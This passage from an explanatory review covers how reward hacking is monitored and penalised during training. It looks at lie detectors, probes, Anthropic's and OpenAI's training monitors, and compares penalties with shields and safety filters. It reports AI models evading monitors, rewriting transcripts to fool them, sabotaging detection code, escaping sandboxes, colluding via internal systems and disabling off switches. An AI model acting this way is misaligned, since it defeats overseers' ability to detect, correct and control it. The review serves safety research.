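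The results for biographies were more uneven. A biography counted as a hack if it made many factual claims but fewer than a fifth were true. The improved judge reduced the share of such biographies by 86.2 percentage points, and the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in tests before training but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

The judge didn't make the biographies accurate either. An encyclopedia article supported 32% of their claims on average, up from 11% without a monitor. Models trained without the double credit for facts reached 49%, so correcting the reward worked better than monitoring its effects. Wong and colleagues also set the improved probes' thresholds using examples of the hacks they wanted to prevent, which developers may not have. They note that no intervention in the study fully prevented hacking without some loss of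 performance.

### When detectors made models honest

Some models become honest when they train against a detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when this happens, using 65,000 pairs of true and false answers. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either admits or denies a recent fault. A lie detector trained on a small part of the data helped to label the rest. In the labelling, an undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1 point.

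Models that generated their own answers and learned from the scores lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. If the detector had missed lies at random, a lie would have earned 2 − 3t points on average, where t is the fraction of lies caught, and telling the truth would have scored higher once the detector caught more than a third of them. But its mistakes were not random, so a model that could try many answers learned to tell the lies the detector missed, which earned 2 points each.

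Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **High recall.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. With one that caught 57%, it was 93%.
- **Staying close to the original model.** Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which here was fairly honest. With a detector of about 70% recall, strengthening this penalty brought lying down towards zero, and weakening it produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers.
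- **Little exploration.** Models that learned only from the fixed pairs of answers, without generating any of their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall. They couldn't test which lies would pass.

The detector labelled the data before training began, so these models never affected what it read. The honesty at high recall may also be fragile. Cundy and Gleave suspect that undetected lies were too rare in the data for the reward model, which scored the answers, to learn to score them higher. When they used a more powerful reward model, lying generally increased. Larger models might learn from the same rare cases.

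Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, report a clearer success. They prepared a monitor on GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked, using texts about hacking written by another model. Then they trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming tasks with known loopholes. They deducted points for passages that the monitor flagged and withheld the reward for passing the tests from heavily flagged answers. In three runs of 720 steps, twice the original training length, hacking stayed near zero, and the models solved more new problems without hacking than models trained without a monitor. After training, the unchanged monitor still detected nearly all known hacks.

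One likely reason is the monitor's high recall. On 553 answers from a version of the model that had already learned to hack, the monitor found every hack and raised 14 false alarms, 10 of them on answers whose reasoning did contain hacking-related passages. The probe in Wong and colleagues' programming task missed about half of the hacks. The model's instructions also described the loopholes and told it not to use them. An ordinary linear probe built from the same texts suppressed hacking about as well, so the monitor's more elaborate design doesn't explain the result. However, the study identified hacks using fixed rules for known exploits, so a new kind of exploit could have counted as an honest success.

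The results also depended on how training used the monitor's score. In another version, the learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the score, instead of deducting points. By the end of these runs, known hacks no longer set off the monitor.

### The same score for very different behaviour

In most real training, nobody has true labels for hacks, so the monitor's score may be the only sign of whether a penalty has worked. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested how much that score reveals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems, showing it one test per problem and rewarding it for passing that test. The usual hack was to write the expected answer into the program. Two more tests per problem were hidden from the model and did not affect the reward.

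Two of Zhou and Tao's monitors estimated how early in its reasoning a model had settled on its final answer, since models tend to settle on hacks early. They trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed. All six runs ended with a median monitor score of zero, the best possible, but three of the models hacked in 9% to 16% of their answers and the other three in 88% to 94%. The average scores were no more informative. For one monitor, the model that hacked most had the lowest average of the three.

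Their third monitor was a probe, and its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three models trained against it hacked in more than 95% of their answers. In this case the setup was at fault, because Zhou and Tao had tested the probe on activations at the end of the program, but during training it read a later position, where it gave almost everything the same score. All three monitors had passed the same accuracy test before training began.

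The study had only three runs per monitor, so it can't estimate how often such training fails. The penalty also compared each answer only with others to the same problem, which made a score near zero easy to reach. But the study does show that the same score can accompany mostly honest behaviour or almost constant hacking. The hidden tests distinguished the two cases. In the three better runs, 70% to 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the other runs.

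A developer who trains against a monitor therefore also needs to check the agent's behaviour in a way that doesn't affect the reward. Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with a second, independent one. If only the training monitor shows a large improvement, the agent has probably learned to conceal its violations. But a second monitor of the same kind may share the first one's weaknesses, as the three extra judges in Wong and colleagues' study did. Testing the outcome directly is safer. Zhou and Tao did this with hidden tests, and Khalifa and colleagues did it by recalculating the arithmetic from the original puzzle.

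Such a check may be too slow or expensive to run on every answer, but a modest random sample is often enough to find hacks. If 2% of answers are hacks, a sample of 150 will include at least one about 95% of the time. The check still detects failures only on the cases it tests, so a program with enough memorised answers could pass the hidden tests too.

Developers also have to keep the check out of decisions that shape the agent. If they release whichever version scores best on it, they select for versions that it scores too highly. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that repairing only the loopholes a monitor finds could gradually favour hacks it can't detect, although they had not yet found evidence of this. For the household robot, the check could be a pressure mat under the bedroom carpet. The owner would read it now and then, and its readings would never reach the program that awards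 the points.

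## How AI laboratories use monitors during training

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors its training runs but does not use the monitors' output to calculate the reward. Its models learn in many separate environments, each with a task, some tools and a grader whose score for the result is the reward. The monitors are separate programs that read records of the same episodes and report to staff.

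### Who reads a training run

In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it logs every trace from reinforcement learning, so staff can investigate an episode long afterwards unless the log has been tampered with. Before training, an automated review looks for environments where a model could cheat or where the instructions don't match the rewards. During training, monitors check episodes for signs of reward hacking and other misbehaviour.

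The monitors are mostly language models. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a review of 13 Anthropic model cards, describes a pattern in which the company's best current model monitors the training of the next one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the training of Claude Mythos 5.1 for "grader awareness", or reasoning about how the work will be scored. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 received each full transcript with a description of the behaviour and answered yes or no to whether it was present. Its instructions excluded episodes whose prompt mentioned a grader, since awareness is expected there.

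The table lists the main readers and what their output leads to.

| Reader | What it reads | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Graders and preference models | The model's answers and actions | A reward or a penalty |
| Environment review | Tasks and grading code | Staff repair or remove the environment |
| Training monitors | Transcripts of training episodes | A report, after which staff may repair environments or undo some training |
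| The same monitors, applied to example transcripts | Data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples | The sample is dropped |
| Escape classifier in evaluations | Actions, before they run | The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |

People also read some transcripts themselves. For Mythos Preview, researchers spent tens of hours checking transcripts from training and from automated behaviour tests. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or by text search, without relying on a model's scores, and found few important cases that the monitors had missed. Such checks matter because a Claude model that monitors another Claude model might share its blind spots, or even deliberately hide its misbehaviour.

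### What follows an alarm

In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff restored a version of the model from before it learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

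By spring, every flag needed a human decision, and Anthropic was producing new environments faster than staff could check them or repair the flawed ones. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after repair. Some flawed environments had stayed in training longer because reviewers had dismissed correct alarms as false positives.

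The repaired process still missed some problems. During Mythos 5.1's training, some environments in which the model operates a computer rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. The habit spread to environments that the model had not trained in. Anthropic then audited every environment of this type and removed the faulty ones, but only from future runs, so Mythos 5.1 kept what it had already learned.

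After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier for them similar to the one that blocks escapes in evaluations, but modified it so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Anthropic does not say what it changed. If a classifier ends an episode before the model can earn its reward, it in effect penalizes the model for detected escape attempts, which gives the model a reason to evade detection.

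Alarms sometimes lead to a penalty indirectly. When employees first used Mythos Preview, it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or deleted things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic built new training environments that provoke such behaviour and penalize it. These environments give no reward for finishing the task, so the model gains nothing by breaking the rules in ways that are harder to detect. This is close to Hochberg's remedy of removing the reward for all cheating, detected or not. But it covers only the new environments, and in the others a violation that is hard to detect may still help the model finish its task.

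### How much the monitors catch

Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. About 90% of them set off the monitor often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe problem. A hack that earns high reward will occur in many episodes, and the monitor needs to catch only some of them to reveal it, so the figure is not the monitor's recall on a single episode. It is therefore less reassuring about rare behaviour, and Anthropic accepts that the monitors might miss dangerous actions that happen only occasionally.

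The monitor did not reliably catch models that did only the part of a task that the grader would check, or a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In both cases, the transcript contains no obvious act of cheating. Detecting these failures requires knowing what a complete or correct answer would look like, which is the same difficulty that caused the grader to fail.

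Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to notice them. When the model had one attempt per hack, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still set off the monitor often enough to count as severe. In another test, the model had up to 50 attempts per hack and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for severe in that test.

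Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because its models never train against the monitor and so can't learn its weaknesses. This view is reasonable as long as the monitor's scores aren't part of the reward. The test also gives a rough idea of what would happen if they were. A model trained on those scores wouldn't see the monitor's reasoning, but it could make far more than 50 attempts.

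### Cheating rates from one model to the next

Anthropic has built monitors for reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model whose tendency to hack went unnoticed until late in its training. The published hacking rates for later models are hard to compare because they measure different things.

*Section 4a*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports flagged behaviour in about 0.01% to 0.2% of training episodes. A companion page, *Reward Hacking*, reports that several hundred thousand transcripts were reviewed. In 300,000 episodes, 0.01% is only 30, so a tiny false positive rate could account for all of them. People would have to check the flagged episodes to rule this out.

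The same model cheated far more often on coding tasks designed to be impossible. It hacked in 37.5% of attempts, and in 20.0% when the instructions told it not to. The training figures average over a mixture of tasks, most of which a capable model can presumably solve. Hochberg's model predicts the most cheating on tasks the agent doubts it can solve.

Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of hacking, and that 6% were actively exploitative. For Mythos 5.1, three months later, Opus 4.8 flagged grader awareness in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate hardly rose during training. The first figure covers hidden awareness in selected environments and the second covers awareness that the model expressed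 in its text during long episodes, so they don't show an increase between the models. Anthropic believes that most of the flagged episodes involved no gaming of the grader, and reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

Outside testers have found much higher rates on tasks that invite cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a report by the evaluator METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test. Earlier METR tests, from 2025, suggest that instructions help little. A model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. These three figures are all multiples of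 5%, which would fit about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

The review also finds that studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more. A study by the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which uses tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found the same trend, but its exception was Claude models. The benchmark SpecBench found that more capable models hack less.

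A low rate may also reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, in environments that invite cheating. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous model's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The research took only a couple of days, and the effect comes from a single environment. If the effect holds more widely, a developer could mistake better recognition of tests for better behaviour.

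### When hacking spreads beyond the task

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), a team led by Anthropic researchers, found that reward hacking in training can have effects well beyond bad code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack, either in extra training documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to those hacks.

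The model learned to hack its rewards, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that no environment had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training, based on human preferences in chat-like conversations, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, so testing only conversations would not have revealed the problem.

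They found three mitigations that worked:

- Stop the model from hacking in the first place, for example by repairing the environments.
- Use a wider variety of situations in safety training, including ones where the model acts as an agent.
- Tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting.

The third reduced misaligned behaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked in over 99% of episodes. A possible explanation is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it. The method can also interfere with monitoring. One of the hacks that Anthropic's training monitor missed in the tests above went unflagged because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible.

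The experiment made hacking more likely than in an ordinary run, because the researchers supplied the hacks and chose vulnerable environments. In a newer experiment that partly avoids this problem, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in at least one training run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it was supposed to stay on, and attacked other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

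Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much, so the hacking environments are the likely cause. Their share of training was far higher than in production, where the April review flagged somewhat more than 10% of environments for faults of all kinds. Anthropic suspects that its remaining flawed environments contributed to the real break-ins of 2026, but the experiment can't establish that.

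### Rewards and repairs at OpenAI

Rogero describes two cases from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In the first, OpenAI trained a reward model, a judge whose score feeds into the reward, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models in training learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train later models, which picked up the same habit. A small bias in the judge was enough to cause this, without any model cheating or concealing anything.

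In the second case, models in training spent more than two months exploiting an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company revoked the models' access, repaired the flaws they had used and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

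Repairing an environment removes an opportunity to cheat, but the model keeps whatever it has already learned from cheating. This is a reason to undo some of the training as well, as Anthropic did in February. Undoing training is practical only if the monitor detects the cheating early, because three days of training are much easier to discard than two months.

### The dispute over the reward

Anthropic states that it does not directly train against its training monitors, its alignment tests or the monitors it uses after release. Its reasoning follows the standard machine learning practice of setting aside some data for a final test and never using it to adjust the model. When a monitor finds a problem, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it, use that test to develop a fix, and draw the training data for the fix from a third source. Staff can then use the original monitor to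 check whether the fix works in situations it was not tuned for.

Anthropic acknowledges that this separation is incomplete because staff act on what the monitors find, so Baker and colleagues' warning about selective repairs applies here. But the pressure is much weaker than with a penalty, because a penalty changes the reward in every flagged episode, while staff make comparatively few decisions, usually about a whole environment.

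Keeping a monitor out of the reward also takes careful engineering. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error let the reward code read the model's private reasoning. Anthropic had meant to exclude this reasoning from the reward so that training would not encourage the model to disguise it. The error affected tasks in computer use, office work and some scientific subjects, as well as the training of two earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning.

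*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticizes the company for this ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood points out that it was at least the second such error and that a check of 100 random reward inputs would probably have found it. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For errors this rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

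Redwood worries more broadly that companies will rely on these measurements to decide whether much more capable models are safe. A developer that has unknowingly trained against a monitor will trust it too much. But Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suspects that Claude sometimes reasons in its visible answers, which training does reward and penalize, and that the effect of this training carries over to its private reasoning.

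In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI similarly advised developers not to base rewards on a model's reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently following this advice. The advice does not rule out penalties from a monitor that reads only actions or final answers.

One argument for using every signal is that if a monitor detects a hack and does nothing, the hack keeps its reward and training reinforces it until somebody repairs the environment. At Anthropic in early 2026, the queue for repairs was growing. If hacking also spreads to other behaviour, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found, each week of delay could do lasting damage. A penalty takes effect immediately and needs no human decision. Penalties can also succeed, as they did in experiments by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, whose monitor had very high recall.

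According to Rogero, the Qwen Team, which develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that monitoring and penalizing specific patterns of hacking reduces the problem without eliminating it. The team also blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to stop coding agents from looking up solutions, but the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

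Critics reply that penalizing only detected hacks selects for undetected ones. In an online discussion of Mythos Preview, *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic*, one commenter argued that the safest response to hacking is to restart the run with repaired environments. Restarting answers the objection about delay only if the developer is able to discard the training already done and the monitor has identified every environment that needs repair.

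A developer can also penalize bad behaviour with one monitor and keep another in reserve. Anthropic already does something similar. Its graders and new environments penalize bad behaviour, while its training monitors stay separate. This arrangement is weaker when both monitors are versions of the same model, and it may become harder to maintain. Mythos 5.1 controls the content of its own reasoning better than most earlier Claude models, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it will be harder to monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic also wrote that improving its monitoring of reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

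## How rewarding compares with other ways of overseeing an agent

The household robot learns nothing from a penalty for entering the bedroom until it has gone in, usually many times. An owner who can't accept even one visit needs a method that works before the robot enters. She could fit a lock, have an engineer prove that the robot's route never leads there, or have the robot ask her before it opens a door. Another method is to leave the robot alone and check on it later. The table compares these methods with rewards.

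| Method | When it acts | What it needs | What it guarantees | What remains after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a written rule | After each step | A way to recognise violations | Nothing about any single run | The agent's learned habits |
| Reward learned from people | After an answer or episode | Many examples of people's judgements | Nothing about any single run | The agent's learned habits |
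| Blocking | Before each action | A way to predict violations | No violations, if the predictions are right | Protection while the blocker stays on |
| Checking in advance | Before the agent runs | A model of the agent and its surroundings | No violations in any run of the model | A proof, until the agent or its surroundings change |
| Asking a person | Before a risky action | An agent that asks and a person who judges well | Nothing if the agent doesn't ask | The habit of asking |
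| Later audit | After the run | Records, and time to study them | Nothing, but it gives evidence about past runs | Findings that people can act on |

### Blocking actions before they happen

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and lets only safe actions through. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm builds the shield from these before training begins.

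In one shielding example, an agent learns to run a 100-litre hot water tank cheaply. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the agent opens or closes the inlet valve, it must leave it that way for three seconds. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve again. A reward monitor that checks for overflow would not penalise the agent for opening the valve, only for the overflow that may follow. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 can drain away once the valve closes.

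To find these limits, the algorithm sets up a game between the agent, which picks actions, and the environment, which can respond in any way the model allows. It then finds every position from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, however the environment responds. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such position. The tank game has 602 positions, and building the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

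The shield therefore depends on the accuracy of its model. If a plumber adds a tap that draws 2 litres per second, the tank can run dry even though the shield works as designed. A reward monitor with a level sensor would detect the empty tank. The shield also only forbids actions, so the agent still needs rewards to learn its task.

MoVEMo, the monitor for simulated cars, could penalise a dangerous action but not stop it. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2019) presents monitors that can do both. Each monitor enforces one invariant, a condition that must hold throughout, such as "never move forward when facing water". The designer decides whether a monitor only adjusts the reward or also blocks the action. After blocking an action, the monitor either substitutes one the designer specified or makes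 the agent propose another.

The researchers tested the monitors in 150 random two-room grids, where a quarter of the free cells held deadly water. Agents with monitors never stepped into it. Agents without monitors lost 10 points for each death, and in successful training runs they died an average of 2,664 to 8,302 times, depending on grid size. This is good evidence for blocking if the sensors are never wrong, an assumption the researchers state. On the largest grids, 66% of runs with monitors succeeded, compared with 2% without. That gap is harder to interpret because two of the five monitors did part of the task for the agent by switching on lights and opening doors.

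These monitors look one step ahead, which is enough for an agent that can always stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tests its shield on a simulated car that can't always stop, because at each step there is a 30% chance that it repeats its last move, whatever the agent chooses. The shield estimates the safety of a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction. If a manoeuvre has ten steps and each is 99% safe, the whole manoeuvre is about 90% safe (0.99¹⁰). The shield learns these estimates from experience, so it needs no model of how the car moves.

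A shield that makes unsafe manoeuvres less likely allowed 75% fewer violations than a one-step shield when it learned alongside the agent, and 98% fewer when it had learned beforehand. It can't rule violations out, because the agent can still choose an unsafe manoeuvre. For example, if the agent would otherwise choose equally often between a manoeuvre that is 90% safe and one that is 10% safe, the shield still lets it choose the second a tenth of the time.

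### Penalties and blocking on the same task

Ascari and colleagues also trained agents with penalties alone. They tried six penalties, from 0.1 to 1 point per violation, and gave 1 point for reaching the goal. On the map with the unreliable car, these agents learned the task but averaged between 94 and 112 violations per run, depending on the penalty. Compared with the best of these penalties, the shield reduced violations by 79% when it learned alongside the agent and by 99% when it had learned beforehand. The 99% figure may overstate the benefit, because the earlier learning requires driving to collect data, and the count seems to leave out any violations during that driving.

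On a larger map, where the safe route is a long detour, agents without penalties reached the goal, but no penalised agent did, even with the smallest penalty. The penalised agents probably lost points for moving about long before they could find the goal, so they learned to avoid penalties and never discovered the point they could gain by reaching it. They still averaged about 140 violations each.

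An agent may learn its task and still break the rule. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent lost 1 point whenever it slipped into lava. It learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. The penalty may have been too small, since a 1% risk of slipping would lower its reward by only 0.01 points on average. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that agents with a strong penalty but no shield were generally less safe than shielded agents. The shield in that paper learned a model of the environment during training, and in most environments it allowed about as few violations as a shield with the true model.

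Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also tested how agents behave once the safety filter is removed. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits slightly smaller than the figure, so it couldn't follow the path exactly without breaking them. Some agents lost a fixed amount of reward for every step outside the limits. Others trained with a filter that uses a model of the drone to look 20 time steps ahead and changes unsafe commands as little as necessary. These agents lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction. They also started every episode from a safe position, which accounts for some of their advantage.

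| Training | Training steps outside the limits | Final score with filter | Final score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Penalty of 1 | 74.5% | 199 | 207 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

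The scores measure how closely the drone followed the path, up to a maximum of 250. After training, every agent stayed within the limits while the filter was on. All of them left the limits when it was off, but less often if they had been trained with a larger penalty for being corrected. Agents trained with a small penalty relied on the filter so heavily that they could barely fly without it. A penalty weight of 10 prevented this without lowering the score much.

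The task was difficult for the penalised agents because following the path closely meant leaving the limits. The difference would probably be smaller on tasks where the rule and the goal seldom conflict. The filter also performed worse when its model was less accurate. In a more realistic simulation, meant to prepare agents for a real drone, agents with the filter spent between 2.7% and 11.9% of training steps outside the limits, compared with 14.3% for agents with a penalty of 1.

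### What an agent learns from being blocked

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't necessarily teach it to stop attempting them. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that under an older shielding method, the shield often intervened more as training went on. The agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal, and the shield had to keep correcting its course.

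What the agent learns depends partly on how the designer rewards the proposals that the shield blocks. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The designer can penalise the proposed action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever having carried it out. Or the designer can give the proposed action the reward that the substitute earned. Unsafe proposals can then be part of an optimal policy, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. With either option, Alshiekh and colleagues advise leaving the shield on after training. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a benchmark of blocking methods, replacing the action and adding a penalty was among the best-performing methods.

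It also depends on the learning algorithm, as a small test in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed. An agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point more in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

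They trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm reached the same result every time:

- **Q-learning** values an action by assuming that the agent will take the best action next, whether or not a supervisor would allow it. It chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and lost 3 points, however often this happened.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes the next action will be the one its own policy would choose. It behaved like Q-learning.
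- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that actually took place, including the supervisor's changes. It learned that the real task ends badly and moved to the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw unsupervised for 1 point.
- **Evolution strategies** try out variants of a whole policy and keep those that earn more. The resulting policy behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for 3 points.

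Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choice here, although they get the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. In another test, these two left an off switch alone while the other two disabled it. But because they ignore changes to their actions, they also drank whisky that made their later moves unreliable, which the others didn't. The proofs behind these results cover agents that keep a table of values and try every action in every state, so agents built on neural networks may behave differently.

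Penalising corrections also gives the agent a reason to get unsafe actions past the blocker. This does little harm if the blocker applies a correct rule to accurate data, because the agent can then avoid corrections only by proposing safe actions. A blocker that has learned what to block is easier to fool. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned blocker.

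### Checking every run in advance

A robot that makes 20 moves and chooses among three doors each time can take about 3.5 billion routes. A monitor can check a route only when the robot takes it, but a model checker covers every route by examining each room once for each state of the rule's automaton. This is enough because what can happen next depends only on the room and the automaton's state. The proof is about the model, so it doesn't cover a door that somebody adds later.

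Learning makes a policy harder to verify, because every update changes it and a proof about the old policy may not apply to the new one. Shielding avoids this problem by checking which actions are safe regardless of which policy chooses them, so the proof still holds when the policy changes. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the environment. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may break the rule if the model and the real environment allow different transitions.

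A monitor can help here by checking whether the real system stays within the proof's assumptions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a method in which engineers prove that a model of a controller is safe, and a tool derives a monitor that checks whether the model allows each action. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield could also raise an alarm, because it tracks the model as the agent acts and can detect when the environment does something the model ruled out. In their construction, however, the shield then permits every action, since its guarantee no longer applies. A cautious designer would have it stop the agent and alert a person instead.

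### Learning the reward from people

Some requirements are hard to write as rules. If the owner wants the robot to handle her things gently, she can watch pairs of short recordings and say which she prefers. A reward model, usually a neural network, then learns to give the preferred recording a higher score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

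where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A difference of 2 points, for example, corresponds to a preference of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices, and the agent then receives the scores as rewards.

The main advantage of training a reward model on human ratings is that the raters don't have to foresee every kind of damage. A person who notices a scuffed wall in a recording can rate the recording lower, and the reward model may learn to penalise similar damage elsewhere.

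A written rule is easier to inspect than a reward model. Anyone who read the formula in the Taxi exercise carefully could see the mistaken penalty for illegal pick-ups. Nobody can read a reward model like that, and the bias of the one at OpenAI that favoured goblins showed only in the models it trained. A rule makes the same mistake every time, whereas a reward model is least reliable in situations unlike its examples, and an agent seeking high scores tends to end up in such situations. The reward model also inherits the mistakes of the people who judged the recordings, who can't mark down what the camera didn't show. Mallozzi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for blocking. Their hand-written monitors recognise fewer kinds of violation than a blocker trained on human interventions, but always block the violations they specify.

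People can also grade each step of a language model's reasoning. A solution to a maths problem may contain two errors that cancel out, and a reward based only on the answer would reinforce both. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on individual steps clearly beat feedback on final answers in mathematics. If the reward is the sum of the grades, the model can increase it by padding its solution with trivial correct steps, much as the tray robot could gain reward by loading and unloading its mug. Using the lowest grade as the reward removes that incentive. Grading steps for correctness differs from penalising a model for admitting in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which can teach it to conceal the intention.

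### Asking a person when needed

Nobody can watch an agent all day, so Overman and Bayati studied whether an agent and its overseer can learn when to consult. The agent's policy for the task itself stays fixed. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the overseer chooses at the same time whether to trust the agent or check. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Both receive the same reward,

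R = −λ·(unsafe action) − c_ask·(agent asks) − c_over·(overseer checks),

where each bracket is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

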